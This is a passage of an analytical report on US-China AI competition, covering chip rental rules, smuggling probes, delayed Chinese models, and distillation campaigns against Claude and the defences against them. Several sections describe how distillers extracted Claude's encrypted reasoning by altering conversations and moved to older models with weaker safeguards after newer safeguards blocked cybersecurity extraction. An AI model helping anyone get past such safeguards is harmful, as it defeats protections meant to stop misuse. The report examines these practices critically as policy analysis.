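The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles), or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On 750 chips as fast as DeepSeek's, V3 would have taken five months to train and V4 Pro 15 months. The rule therefore allows experiments and smaller models but makes training a competitive flagship very slow. A Chinese company could try to rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, which would work for serving users but not for a single large training run.

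The rule will also be difficult to enforce because it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run these systems on a huge scale, and an inspector would have to distinguish that work from training a language model. The legal basis is open to challenge too. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, but it had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers were sufficient.

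Data centres that already rent to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), so nobody knows yet how much capacity Chinese developers will lose.

### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and Nvidia customer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) confirmed that Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 for possible export violations. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore has been investigating separately since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Greenwood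 and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

The more serious claims come from the press. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an October 2025 investigation that accused Megaspeed of helping move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. It also relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws, and Nvidia says it had Commerce Department permission for its shipments.

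If the $2 billion figure is right, it matters a lot for estimates of Chinese computing power. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of a server, $2 billion would buy 50,000 chips, about 25 times as many as in the cluster that trained V3. But neither government has shown that the chips reached China or which developer used them.

### Late flagships

The clearest reported effect on release dates comes from Reuters, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but released the much smaller GLM-5.4 instead. GLM-5.5 may now slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has released a major model roughly every six months. A person familiar with the company said the interval could grow to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas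 chips, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027.

Tom's Hardware attributed Z.ai's delay to reduced access to chips. Reuters instead reported that GLM-5.5 had fallen behind partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and that the chip rule, then a week old, threatened to delay it further. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but official company statements are no more reliable. When the US government put Z.ai on the Entity List in 2025, the company said the listing would have no substantial impact on its business, according to Bloomberg's *US Blacklists Tencent-Backed AI Startup as Tech Curbs Deepen* (2025).

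Moonshot is more exposed than most because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, looked for capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Alibaba also depends on overseas Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware.

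### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek has moved further than most developers towards using Chinese chips. In August 2025 it delayed a model because training on Huawei hardware had failed, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). It has since been adapting its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to CANN, Huawei's equivalent.

The V4 paper reports that DeepSeek tested a method for running mixture-of-experts models on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, and that it made ordinary use 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. Running a model is easier than training one, though. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that adjusted all of the V4 models' parameters on a large Ascend system. Pretraining a flagship model from scratch is much harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without serious faults.

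Huawei's chips are also slower. Tom's Hardware lists the forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 1,000 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, half the speed of an H100. With 4-bit numbers it reaches 2,000 trillion, compared with 35,000 to 50,000 trillion for Nvidia's new Rubin chip. Huawei can partly make up for this with larger clusters, and DeepSeek's design helps because it needs little bandwidth between chips. According to the V4 paper, a connection is fast enough if it carries one byte for every 6,144 operations. By that measure, the 950DT would need about 160 gigabytes per second, and Huawei promises 2,000. The processors themselves are the bottleneck, and China has trouble making enough of them. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

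### Efficiency or access?

Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier despite the export controls, and there are two main explanations. They may have learned to do more with fewer chips, or they may have had more of the restricted chips than the controls were supposed to allow.

The V3 figures are strong evidence that DeepSeek trained the model efficiently. It needed 2,048 H800 chips for less than two months, and Nvidia could legally sell those chips to China until October 2023. The same cluster could complete even V4 Pro's main training in about five and a half months, so neither model is in itself evidence of smuggling. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research put more emphasis on compressing models and running them efficiently after the export controls of October 2022. The H800's links between chips were slower than the H100's, and DeepSeek reduced the resulting delay by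 transferring data while the chips were calculating.

Chips still matter to efficient developers, because having more of them allows more experiments and larger models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Access probably matters most for the very large models of 2026. In a letter reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips overseas. Moonshot expects a rental ban to double the time between its major models, which suggests that it could not achieve the same results with the chips available in China.

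The new rule will test whether access matters most. If it does, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind after February 2027, while developers that have already adapted to Chinese chips should hold up better. Stronger defences against distillation complicate the comparison because they arrived at about the same time. The distinction Chan drew between the two in comments to VOA helps separate their effects. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, so blocking it should delay interim updates first, whereas a shortage of chips should mainly delay flagships that need new pretraining. If Moonshot kept improving Kimi K3 for a year but could not finish K4, that would point to a chip shortage.

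An independent laboratory could measure the efficiency gain directly by training small models with DeepSeek's old and new recipes on identical chips. Another useful test, and the one Chan prefers, is how well Chinese models perform when trained entirely on domestic chips. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 may already be such a model, but a single developer's claim, without training logs or chip hours, isn't enough to settle the question.

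### What Chinese developers can still learn from American papers

Much of what makes V4 efficient began in published American research. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the form of attention that all these models use. Meta researchers published a method for training a model to predict several tokens at once, which DeepSeek has used since V3. In 2024, the American researcher Keller Jordan and his colleagues published Muon, the procedure that adjusts most of V4's parameters during training. Moonshot adapted it for large models the following year, and DeepSeek adopted most of Moonshot's changes and added its own.

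American companies now publish far less about how they build their best models, so competitors can learn less from their papers. Competitors can still learn what is possible from a system card. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading partly because followers can see from frontier models which direction to take. A Chinese developer that reads of a large jump in a model's ability to exploit browser flaws knows that the problem can be solved and roughly how to measure success. Developers can learn more from open-weight American models such as gpt-oss, and Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers use American open-source models extensively.

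Chinese developers can also learn from one another, as they did with Muon, and American developers can learn from them too. DeepSeek has published its code for running mixture-of-experts models faster on Nvidia chips. The companies with the most Nvidia chips are American, so they stand to gain the most computing power from this code.

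## Usage logs and the distillation dispute

Technical papers and open weights are public, but only the developer of a closed model and the cloud companies that host it can see who uses the model and for what. American developers have used these records to accuse Chinese rivals of distilling their models on a huge scale. They can also learn from the records what those rivals are working on, sometimes before launch.

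### What a developer sees in its traffic

A developer can log the text of each request and answer, the time, the account and its payment method, the IP address, and technical details of the software that sent the request. A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business customer might send that prompt, but it looks suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

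To attribute a campaign, the developer has to work out which accounts belong together and then who runs them. Accounts that share payment methods and send similar requests at coordinated times probably have a single operator, but connecting that operator to a company takes other evidence. Anthropic says that request metadata led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it says it relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans. Metadata that points to a named employee is strong evidence, but timing is much weaker because many AI companies launch similar products within weeks of each other.

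Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through resellers that run thousands of accounts under false identities and mix many customers' requests. As a result, the count for any one company could be too high or too low. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), so a count for one company could include another's traffic. Some resellers also keep copies of their customers' conversations and sell them. A company that buys these can train on Claude's answers without appearing in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, did so.

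The logs also stop at the answer. To train a student model on it, a developer adjusts the student until it gives the teacher's text a high probability. For a request *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student assigns to each token, given the request and the answer so far. This needs only the teacher's text, which an API supplies, and none of its weights. The text is worth more if it includes the reasoning that led to the answer, because the student then learns the steps too. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write practice tasks for reinforcement learning. All of this happens on the student's side, where the teacher's developer can't see it.

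### The February accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, but its requests were unusually varied. It had Claude grade answers against set criteria, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and produce versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship.

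Anthropic says it discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says that when it launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has not published the logs behind this account. If the account is right, MiniMax was following Anthropic's launches day by day and treated a new model as a better source of training material. The fast switch is little evidence of technical skill, because switching can be as simple as changing the model's name in the request. Many ordinary customers also try a new model on its first day, and Anthropic gave no comparable figure for them.

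Anthropic was watching MiniMax just as closely. It could see that the campaign focused on coding and tool use, which was a good clue to what MiniMax's next model would be built for.

### Larger numbers in September

By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers. The daily averages in this table are calculated from the totals and periods that Anthropic gave.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure | Daily average |
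|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | | |
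| SenseTime | not named | no figure | | |

DeepSeek had 80 times as many exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July alone as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Either DeepSeek was using Claude far more or Anthropic had become better at recognising its use, and we can't tell which from the totals.

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September total for Alibaba is at least 122 million higher. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, that difference would take more than 40 days to build up. So either Alibaba stayed close to its peak for much of the summer, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

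Developers used many of these exchanges to rework data they had already collected, not simply to get answers for a student model to copy. Z.ai used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up reasoning it already had. Xiaomi recorded customers' conversations with its MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to collect more of these conversations. This would give Chinese developers another reason to keep prices low, since a popular cheap model also brings in realistic programming tasks.

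According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to learn cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.ai's staff then reportedly switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged to be weaker. A developer that protects its newest model may therefore only push a rival towards an older one.

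Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly using Claude to answer some of their own customers. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, while DeepSeek selected users who reached its models through certain coding tools. It also says both companies kept answers for training. If this is true, anyone who tested DeepSeek through one of those tools at the time may have been measuring Claude's ability while paying DeepSeek's price. CAISI's test of V4 Pro avoided this problem because it ran on the published weights, but tests run through a developer's own service lack that protection.

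A developer that releases open weights has no comparable records of people who run the model on their own hardware. If an American company distilled a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot would have no logs of it. The public evidence will therefore mostly concern Chinese companies using American models, regardless of how much American companies distill Chinese ones.

### From company complaints to a federal advisory

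OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, it wrote to the House committee on competition with China, describing evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", including by new and disguised methods (Defense One, 2026). Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* adds that Microsoft researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek take large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and that Google reported similar attempts on Gemini. The companies described the same practice, but they also shared information and a commercial interest in stopping it.

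The White House took up the complaint on 23 April in a memorandum to federal agencies, identified as NSTM-4 in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. In it, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused mainly China-based organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns but named no companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reported that the administration planned to share intelligence about the campaigns with American developers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reported that on 22 April a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions.

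On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further and named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their joint advisory is numbered AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The list overlaps with Anthropic's but includes StepFun and leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime, so the agencies probably had evidence from other developers too.

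The advisory identifies which developers targeted which models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Moonshot used 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3. The claim about Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September report, in which only one distillation case involved Fable and the only attempt on Fable described is Z.ai's. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for part of that time, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the last stage of K3's training.

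The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes from government direction. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation, found that they contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

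Punishment for distillation has been slow. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not put any company on the Entity List because of distillation. Z.ai was already on the list for another reason. Congress was considering bans on government use of Chinese models, and one proposal would also bar the Defense Department from using models distilled from them. The November chip rule hurts several of the accused companies, but it is a restriction on computing power, not a penalty for distillation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have sued a Chinese developer.

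### How much distillation explains

The advisory describes distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop AI. A count of exchanges gives a sense of the scale of distillation, but it can't establish that distillation is central to the companies' work.

Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 2,000 tokens. Together they would hold

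16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

which is about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges would come to 0.002%. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to only 2% of a training set of that size.

The comparison changes if the tokens go into post-training. By the rule used for V3's training costs, a single pass over 32 billion tokens with a model of V3's size takes

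6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.1 × 10²¹ operations

or about 6,000 chip hours at V3's efficiency. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip hours for all of V3's post-training. An amount of text that hardly registers in pretraining would therefore more than fill the post-training of a 2024 model, though developers now spend far more on that stage.

The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is an assumption. Long programming sessions can use many times that number, but much of it is old text that the model rereads at every step. At 2,000 tokens each, 3.4 million exchanges would total 6.8 billion tokens, which roughly fits the advisory. The Next Web reported that the agencies said Z.ai had taken "billions of tokens" from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Token counts are also a poor measure when Claude acts as a grader, because a grade may be a single number, yet thousands of reliable grades can guide a whole round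 of reinforcement learning.

Even a small number of good answers can be useful for distillation. The Reuters investigation describes a 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. It gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gains were or how weak the student model was before training.

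American officials and people close to the Chinese companies disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doesn't think distillation drives the recent advances. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times.

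Anthropic and the Chinese developers both have a stake in the distillation dispute. Anthropic supports chip controls, and in February it argued that distillation makes them look less effective than they are, because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. Chinese companies that want investors and customers have good reason to credit their own engineers.

The benchmark results partly fit the American view. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, and Chinese models have caught up most in coding and agent tasks. But buying training environments for the same tasks would produce the same pattern.

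A Reuters report carried by The Business Times offers better evidence. It said that stronger defences had slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai, and that Moonshot had started to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The switch suggests that Moonshot could not easily do without distillation. The defences did not stop either company, though, and Z.ai still released GLM-5.4. The claims about each company's slowdown rest on one unnamed person.

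The agencies' word "core" overstates distillation's role if it refers to everything these companies do. An outsider can't copy a model's architecture from its answers, and distillation didn't supply DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining text or its memory-saving methods. As a description of post-training, "core" is plausible for Alibaba and Z.ai, which, if Anthropic's account is accurate, built systems to collect and clean Claude's reasoning. It is less convincing for DeepSeek before the summer of 2026, because Anthropic had attributed so little traffic to the company.

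Including the price of distilled data, which the agencies complained was missing, would also have added little to DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure. Even all 32 billion tokens in the February example would have cost only $800,000 at an assumed $25 per million. A developer that distills saves money by not having to invent the methods and produce the examples itself, and that saving is much harder to estimate.

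Anthropic also found Alibaba using Claude to help build reinforcement learning environments and research new architectures. This is ordinary use of a programming assistant and involves no training on Claude's answers, but it may matter as much as distillation. It would also be harder to detect, since it looks like any other software company's work.

### China's reply and the legal doubts

The Chinese embassy called the April accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials were less dismissive in private when US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. NDTV adds that Chinese developers have asked their own regulator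 where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, so at least some see a legal risk.

American developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, and even the advisory acknowledges that the technique is common. Some Chinese use of American models' answers was also public. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers published a paper on training small Qwen models with material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But neither point addresses the false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys that Anthropic describes, which would be wrong whatever the buyer did with the answers.

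American courts may still offer developers little help. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, but breaking a company's terms is not in itself a crime. Whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is an open question, according to Just Security. A developer that sells answers to any customer will struggle to show that they are secret, though it has a better case for model reasoning that it encrypts. Charges of unauthorised computer access fit the fake accounts better, but prosecutors could rarely enforce them against people in China.

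Just Security therefore recommends using the Entity List first and financial sanctions later, because adding a company to the list requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that it has acted against US interests. Listing a company would be quicker than a trial, but a government agency would decide on evidence that the public can't see.

American developers' complaints about copying are also awkward because authors, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Fortune (2026) placed Anthropic's February accusation in a long-running argument over the line between fraud and standard practice. The American companies can answer that reading a public website is different from opening thousands of accounts under false names, but that distinction is unlikely to satisfy novelists whose books were used for training.

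### Defences, and who else they affect

Anthropic first responded by detecting and banning accounts. This works poorly when a reseller can replace an account within hours, and after one ban Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network of accounts before it acts, asks users it suspects to verify their identity, and has Claude summarise its reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training another model.

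In September Anthropic added a more technical defence. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and software sends it back with the next request so that Claude can continue its work. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by altering the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the conversation has changed and returns an error if it has. The check first applied only to new accounts, but it now covers every API account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

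Honest developers also alter conversations, for example to shorten a long session or change the tools a model can use. They can have the API discard the affected reasoning instead of returning an error, but Claude may then need many more tokens to finish the task.

Anthropic reported in October that its measures had cut the amount of reasoning distillers could extract by 90 to 99%, according to Zhou. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts and begun to charge for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the reduction applies only to what distillers could extract from Claude. They can turn to other models for training material. Anthropic therefore asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, and Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta suggests that its concern was justified. A July article by Uren (2026) had a more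 pessimistic title, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

Anthropic says its detection system's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but the share of flags that are mistaken also depends on how common distillation is. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller, and the system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from distillers and 999 from innocent users, so more than half of the flags would be mistakes. If one request in 100 came from a distiller, about a tenth of the flags would be mistakes. The real numbers could be better, especially if Anthropic combines many signals before it acts against an account.

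The three agencies also suggested that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. Distillers who are banned know to switch accounts, but they would train on altered answers without noticing, which could make the student model worse. The Next Web objected that ordinary customers mistaken for distillers would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Customers who are wrongly blocked at least know it and can complain. In programming or medicine, a subtly wrong answer could do more harm than a refusal.

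The agencies advised developers to inform legitimate researchers, but a developer would first have to recognise them. Someone running a benchmark sends thousands of similar requests about a narrow skill, often through several accounts, which looks much like distillation. A Chinese institute that reaches an American model through a reseller would look even more suspicious. The institute could receive deliberately weakened answers and publish results based on them as a measure of the model's real ability.

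## State intelligence, official statements and talks between the governments

Governments can follow foreign AI developers in ways that companies and testing institutes can't, such as using informants, intercepting messages and questioning returning travellers. Almost all of this work is secret, so the public learns about it from official statements, court cases and press reports based on unnamed officials. Official statements are good evidence of what a government wants others to believe, but not of what its intelligence services know. Court records are more reliable because defendants can contest them, though they cover only people who get caught. Unnamed officials may know the most, but outsiders can't check what they say.

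### What China's security minister wrote

The clearest official text on the Chinese side is a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. It appeared in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Martin (2026) reported in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations can now quickly find large numbers of software flaws, combine them into an attack path and complete complex hacking tasks. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure, but he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

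The passages that Martin quotes contain no test results and no sign that the ministry had used either model. Chen's choice of models was also slightly out of date, because OpenAI had begun to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Articles in official journals take time to write and approve, so the ministry may still have known about Astra. Outsiders can't tell from the essay whether Chinese intelligence knows more about these models than the press has reported.

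Hacking was only one of the six risks Chen listed. The first was threats to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", which he blamed on hostile forces that use generative AI to spread rumours cheaply. The others were espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and alleged monopolies, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military AI. He also criticised "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good", which supports the case for the open-weight models that Chinese companies release.

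Chen left out China's own hacking. Earlier in the year, Recorded Future News, which published Martin's article, had reported on leaked technical documents about a Chinese state-backed training platform. The platform appeared to let users rehearse cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and perhaps train AI to support them. The Chinese government routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks.

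Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that China dismissed US calls for a slowdown at the same time as Chen issued the warnings. If Beijing believes the United States has a dangerous lead in hacking, it has an obvious reason to keep developing its own models.

### Worry about a model that China cannot use

Bloomberg had described similar concerns in August, in a report published by The Business Times as *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. Its main sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, said that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes. Beijing was not preparing immediate action against American developers, but officials were drawing up possible responses, including sanctions and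 adding American developers to a restricted-entity list, in case Washington punished Chinese AI companies.

Chen's essay a month later makes the first part of this account more believable, because an official had publicly described Mythos as a risk. The part about retaliation still depends on the unnamed sources, although China's Commerce Ministry had openly threatened "all necessary measures". Sanctions on Anthropic would have little immediate commercial effect because the company does no business in China.

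Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. This fear has some basis, because Anthropic's distillation reports include conclusions it drew about Chinese companies' projects from their requests. A Chinese engineer who uses Claude through a reseller is giving Anthropic information about Chinese projects, whether or not Anthropic passes it on.

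Mythos is less clearly a weapon of the American state than it looks from Beijing. The Business Times also reported that US officials had banned the federal government from using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over the safeguards the company wanted on military use, and that Anthropic was challenging the ban in court. Chinese planners could hardly rely on the ban, though, because a court might overturn it and the US government could get similar abilities from OpenAI.

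### How Beijing can judge a closed model

Beijing can form a rough idea of what Mythos can do without having access to it. American developers publish hacking results in their system cards, and Britain's AI Security Institute publishes tests of American models with the safeguards switched off. But these results all come from American companies or an American ally, so a suspicious official could believe that the developers exaggerate for commercial reasons or, just as easily, that they conceal their models' most dangerous abilities.

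Chinese testers can also use a public version of the same model. Through a reseller, they can measure how well Claude Fable writes software or solves mathematical problems, though its safeguards will block most of the hacking tests. They can learn more about Claude's hacking skills from older or less protected versions. Days before Chen's essay, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search automatically for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Martin reported that Anthropic had identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. A state agency could learn as much about Claude's hacking skills as these students did.

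Some of a model's effects are publicly visible. When a software company fixes a flaw, specialists can compare the old and new versions to work out what was wrong and how hard it was to find. An unusual number of fixes for hard-to-find flaws suggests that someone has a powerful new tool. Vulnerability reports have reached record levels since June, though Martin notes that cyberattacks have not risen in proportion. Such fixes are a noisy signal of a new model because human researchers and many other models also find flaws, and companies don't always disclose which tool they used.

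Testing Chinese models is probably the best way for Beijing to check what American models can do. Chinese officials already discuss the risks of powerful models with companies such as Alibaba, and Moonshot had a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it published. The officials could ask to see an unpublished model like that attack a test network. Epoch AI's index suggests that the best open-weight models are about six months behind in cybersecurity. If so, Beijing can learn from Chinese models roughly what American models could do six months earlier, and current American models will be better.

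Beijing could not use any of these methods to learn who is using Mythos or for what, which matters more to a security ministry than a benchmark score. Officials would need conventional espionage to find out. Without it, they are likely to plan for the worst case, and they will see Anthropic's refusal to sell to China as further evidence of hostile intent.

Chinese military researchers have used American models. Reuters reported that some had trained systems on the outputs of US models. In an earlier report, from November 2024, it described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool built on an early version of Meta's Llama by researchers including some from the Chinese army's leading research academy. The evidence for ChatBIT is a published academic paper, so it is unusually easy to check. However, the researchers used an old and fairly small open-weight model, so ChatBIT is weak evidence of how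 much access the army has to frontier American models.

### What Washington asks its agencies to find out

In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House told US agencies to prioritise, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. It assigned the work jointly to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. It also asked the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to compare regularly how far American and rival security services have adopted AI. CAISI's tests of Chinese models, described earlier, are the public part of this effort.

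The plan's list of agencies makes sense because the work needs different skills. CAISI can measure a Chinese model after its release, but it can't learn from the weights what the developer will train next or whether officials have asked for changes. Intelligence agencies may be able to find out, but they need technical specialists to judge whether a stolen document describes a real advance. The Energy Department has such specialists in its national laboratories, along with some of the world's largest computers.

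US intelligence agencies publish only short conclusions. In their March 2025 annual threat assessment, they judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to replace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This matches the public goal China set in 2017 of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so it reveals little about secret sources. The judgement also concerns influence, and is not a finding that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence.

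In 2026 the White House also promised to share intelligence about distillation with American developers. Developers have their own logs, and intelligence agencies may know who is behind an account, so each can supply evidence the other lacks. But the public can't tell which claims in September's joint advisory on distillation came from the agencies and which came from the companies.

Export controls also give the US government information, because a company that wants to sell restricted chips to China has to tell the government who wants them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 and was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The government is well placed to know how many H200s Chinese companies have ordered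 legally, but how far China is behind in chips is much harder to establish. Bessent was also defending the administration's chip policy, and his estimate makes that policy look successful.

### People as a source

The best-documented case of a person taking secrets from an American AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the Justice Department, in 2022 and 2023 he copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

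The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. A rival can't get this information from an API, a system card or published weights. It is also what Chinese developers most need if they want to train large models on domestic hardware. But the files date from 2023 or earlier, and many concerned chips that Google designs for itself. The conviction does not establish that the material helped any Chinese frontier model or that Beijing ordered the theft. To prove economic espionage under American law, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government ordered it.

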